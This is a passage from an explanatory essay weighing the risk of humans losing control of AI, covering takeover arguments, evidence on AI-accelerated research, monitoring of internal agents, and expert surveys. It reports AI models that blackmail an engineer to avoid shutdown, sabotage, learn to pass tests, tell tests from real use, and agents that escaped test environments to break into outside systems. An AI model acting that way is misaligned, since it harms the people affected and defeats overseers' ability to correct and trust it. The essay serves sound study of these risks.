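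Even then, the machines might spare people if they cared about them slightly, because people need so little. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that the same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is $77, and that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. But some rich people give small sums to strangers because they care a little about them, so Yudkowsky's argument applies only to machines that do not care at all. A model trained on human writing might pick up some concern for people, or it might only learn to write as though it cared.

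People who find each step plausible can still disagree widely about the conclusion. The table at the start marks five steps as needed for extinction. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. At 95% each, it is about 77%. Yudkowsky has warned against this kind of reasoning because people tend to forget that if the early steps came true, the later ones would look more likely. He is right about the mistake, but knowing about it doesn't tell anyone which probabilities to use. An argument whose steps are all uncertain is a poor basis for either near-certainty or dismissing the danger.

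### Ability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, reject the assumption that a sufficiently clever machine would take control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish ability from power, the capacity to change the world. A brilliant adviser whom nobody listens to has little power despite great ability. Machines gain power when people connect them to bank accounts, laboratories and weapons, and people can decide not to.

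Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly. An invention matters to the economy only after firms have built products with it and reorganised their work around those products. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out for steam engines. In risky fields such as medicine, regulation slows adoption further. A system would have to work well on minor tasks before anyone gave it important ones, so they expect a badly behaved system to fail early, while the damage is small. They recommend ordinary precautions, such as audits, limits on what a system can reach, and defences that work even if the system misbehaves.

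The strongest objection to a sudden takeover is that machines would have to earn power by first doing well in minor tests. But a machine that behaved well until it was powerful, as Bostrom imagined, would pass every one of them. Machines may also gain access that nobody gives them, as a group of OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Software also spreads much more easily than electric motors did, because a company can adopt a new AI model without rebuilding its factory.

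Slow adoption is a much weaker answer to Butler, because his machines never seize anything. In *Erewhon* the change is so gradual that it never offends anyone's sense of what people are due. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that managers and regulators decide at every stage how much control to hand over, and can take it back if things go badly. But they can take it back only while enough people still know how to do the work, and while a company or country that does so can survive competition from those that don't.

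## What evidence and expert opinion say about losing control

When I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion, no machine could help to design its successor, so nobody could test the idea. AI companies now use AI to build AI every day, and researchers can measure how much it speeds up the work. They can also test whether a model keeps to its developers' intended aims in situations outside its training. Nobody can yet test whether people could stop a machine much cleverer than themselves, so the main evidence on that question is what experts expect.

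### How much AI speeds up AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with other figures meant to help outsiders follow its progress.

The estimate uses a scale from 0 to 5 designed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, no person takes part. Anthropic found no work at level 5, but more than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3.

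Anthropic made the estimate by having its own models read internal records, such as Slack messages, and rate how much of the work AI had done. It admits that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The percentage also depends on how research is divided up. Epoch AI has split it into more than sixty tasks, and calls the list a first attempt. AI's share of the work also differs from its share of the progress, since a laboratory assistant may put in most of the hours on an experiment that somebody else thought of.

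METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and tried to measure how fast its models were improving, with access to staff and to results from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on an index combining many benchmark scores, METR found the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate is that the pace has roughly doubled, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. It is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR credits AI with about 80% of the speed-up, though this estimate is also very uncertain. If both central estimates are right, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old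 one.

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure in informal polls, estimating that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Even an accurate estimate would not show how fast the company makes progress. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, making it instantaneous only doubles the researcher's speed. Thomas Kwa of METR has similarly argued that much more code need not mean equally faster research.

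Outsiders cannot properly check METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes checking harder, but said the details would give other developers a road map for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his reply in full. The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

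A company can speed up once, when it gets better tools, and then stay at the new speed, so one doubling of the pace is not an intelligence explosion. If Anthropic stays at twice its old pace, the next three years will bring six years of progress at the old rate. If the pace keeps doubling every year, they will bring 14 years of progress (2 + 4 + 8). METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extends the trend and gets less than a year until AI can improve itself without people. He calls this a naive extrapolation, and it is, because it extends a single uncertain measurement a long way.

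### Research without a human in charge

AI does much worse when nobody tells it which ideas are worth pursuing. Most tests of AI research avoid this difficulty by giving an agent a fixed score to improve and having a program check the result. Other projects have sent papers written by AI to conferences for blind review. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) considers acceptance weak evidence too, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the ones accepted. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

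Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried another method, using the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model is working with data unlike the data it learned from. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for each question. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

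They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and rejected both. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashing machines. They had also started with ideas much like the authors' own, but they dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small and poorly designed tests, and never changed direction afterwards. They left more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

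Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that a machine had written them and might have preferred their own approach, but neither problem is likely to have changed the verdict, since both papers even broke the conference's page limit. More importantly, the result may soon be out of date. Before the experiment, 9 of the team's 11 members expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, and they were wrong.

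These failures are compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic, because people there still choose the questions and AI mostly assists them. The disagreement is about how much judgment AI development needs. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of it is open-ended research and how much is raising a known score by trial and error. Agents are already good at raising known scores and have beaten human experts at tasks such as training a small language model quickly. The autumn's mathematical proofs also show that AI can find new ideas when a computer can check the answer. No such check exists for whether a research question is worth asking, though a reliable AI reviewer could provide one. The reviewers in this experiment rejected two bad papers, but nobody knows whether they would have recognised a good one.

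### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers can train a model to behave well in the situations they anticipate, but to keep control they also need it to behave well in unexpected ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using invented dilemmas that earlier Claude models had handled badly. In one, where an AI learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, some models tried to blackmail him.

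The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas like those used to test it. Its average rate of misbehaviour on tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also had the AI explain its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so the model had mostly learned to pass the tests.

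The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. This matched the best result on the original tests with 1/28 of the data, and the model also did best on the wider audit. The AI in these conversations never had to act or save itself, so the model must have learned something more general than a list of correct actions. In other experiments, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later training by trial and reward.

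Some of the same results are less encouraging. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, still gave different answers when researchers asked what "Claude" thinks than when they asked what "you" think. The training may therefore have shaped a character that the model usually plays, but not everything the model can do. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with smaller models and do not claim that their methods will work on much stronger ones.

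Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why Claude learns more from documents about its principles than from the same material in conversations. They do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Opus 4.5 did not misbehave in the original tests, but they accept that Anthropic's audits cannot rule out situations in which it would choose to do something catastrophic.

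Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given the same training in good behaviour can end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares could cite this to support their view that rewarding good behaviour does not determine a machine's goals. Their critics could answer that the researchers chose the documents, and so had found another way to influence the models' values.

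All of this work judges a model's aims by its behaviour in tests, which helps only if a model with bad aims would behave differently from a safe one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous aims, and that a safe model passes the tests 99% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 2.5%. If a dangerous model can recognise a test and passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 19%.

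Faster research makes small failures more serious. Anthropic has warned that as models build their successors, rare faults could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them", in a report quoted by The Decoder. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on its aims intact, and nobody repaired any damage, the aims would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. People can repair damage only if they notice it and have time. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, a count the company calls conservative, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*.

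### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had left test environments and broken into outside systems. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after one such case.

This shows that safeguards failed and that an agent pursuing a task may do harmful things nobody asked for, but not that the agents wanted freedom or power. An agent that has to win a hacking exercise may treat a real company's server as part of the exercise. Stronger evidence of a lasting aim would be an agent that hid its actions from its developers, continued after they told it to stop, or sought the same kind of access during many unrelated tasks.

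But a machine can be dangerous without any such aim. An agent that breaks into a server to finish its work is pursuing an instrumental goal of the kind Omohundro described. Kirgis and colleagues, however, found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a better grade. The agents usually abandoned attractive claims when the data contradicted them.

Noticing a problem in time is also getting harder. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. That is at least 21,000 blocked decisions, though many may have been harmless mistakes. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week, and people saw about 50 of them. Anthropic now relies largely on other machines to avoid the position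 of Wiener's factory owner, who did not know that he needed to stop the machine.

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged in February 2026 that AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control for good, but were improving at relevant ones, such as working without supervision. It also warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use. The experts still disagreed about how likely people are to lose control. The report came out nine months before METR's assessment, so its judgment of what AI could do may be out of date.

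### What experts expect

The largest survey of AI researchers is now mainly of historical interest. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues reported the answers that 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues gave in late 2023. They asked randomly chosen groups for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with slightly different wording:

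| Cause and period in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The last row should not have the highest figures, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. Mentioning a particular cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

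Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When they were asked about fully automating every occupation, their date was 2116, although an occupation consists of tasks. They were also too cautious about the near future. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, they thought AI might be able to download and fine-tune a language model by itself as soon as 2028. By 2026, a benchmark already scored agents on fine-tuning small models.

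Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate goals. Many were therefore judging the danger without knowing one of the main arguments for it.

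In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. Someone who expected billions of people to live on under the control of machines would therefore have answered zero in the tournament but could have given a high figure in the survey by Grace and colleagues.

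### Why the forecasts are weak evidence

There are no past cases of a species building machines more intelligent than itself, so forecasters can't check their estimates of losing control the way a weather forecaster can check a 10% chance of rain against thousands of similar days. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a few years, and that skill may not carry over to this one. In 2022 they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

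Experts close to the work have made the same kind of mistake more recently. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. These errors are a good reason to doubt forecasts that powerful AI is far off, but a weaker reason to raise the probability of disaster, because someone can be wrong about when such machines will arrive and right about whether people could control them.

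Respondents also select themselves. About 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and between 38% and 51% of those, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. If half of the respondents held that view, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 7.5%, if no nonrespondents shared it, to 92.5%, if they all did. The true share is probably nowhere near either extreme, but we can't determine it from the survey alone.

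The surveys show that fear of losing control is common among people who know the technology, and that most of them do not think disaster is the most likely outcome. But the surveys are no use for precise calculations. Suppose a disaster would do 99 times as much harm as success would do good, so that building is worthwhile only if the risk is below 1%. Going ahead would then be justified by the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, but not by the AI experts' estimate of 3%.

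### What would change a reasonable person's mind

People who fear losing control can fairly point to the doubled pace at Anthropic and to the agents that broke out. People who think the fear is exaggerated can point to the failed research projects and to training that carried over from giving advice to taking action. New results could move either group:

| Question | Would make losing control look likelier | Would make it look less likely |
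|---|---|---|
| Does progress feed on itself? | Outside evaluators find that each doubling of the pace takes less time than the last | The pace levels off even as AI does more of the work |
| Can AI do research alone? | Original authors start accepting papers by agents that worked without direction | Much stronger agents keep failing at judgment as they improve at engineering |
| Do intended aims last? | A model that passed every audit misbehaves once it has real power | Training in principles still works for the strongest models, in tests they cannot recognise |
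| Can people stay in charge? | An agent hides its actions or resists a shutdown during ordinary work | Developers reliably catch and stop agents that outside teams have secretly trained to misbehave |

Some of these results would be stronger evidence than others. A model that behaved well for a year and then turned on its users would be very hard to explain if its aims were good. Another year of good behaviour would be weaker evidence, because both sides expect it from a safe model and Bostrom also expects it from a dangerous one that is still too weak to act. Reassurance would have to come from other evidence, most likely from researchers learning to read a model's aims from its internal workings. They could test a method for doing this by giving models secret aims and checking whether a second team that did not know the aims could find them. If the method kept working as models grew stronger,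 people who now expect disaster would have good reason to be less afraid.
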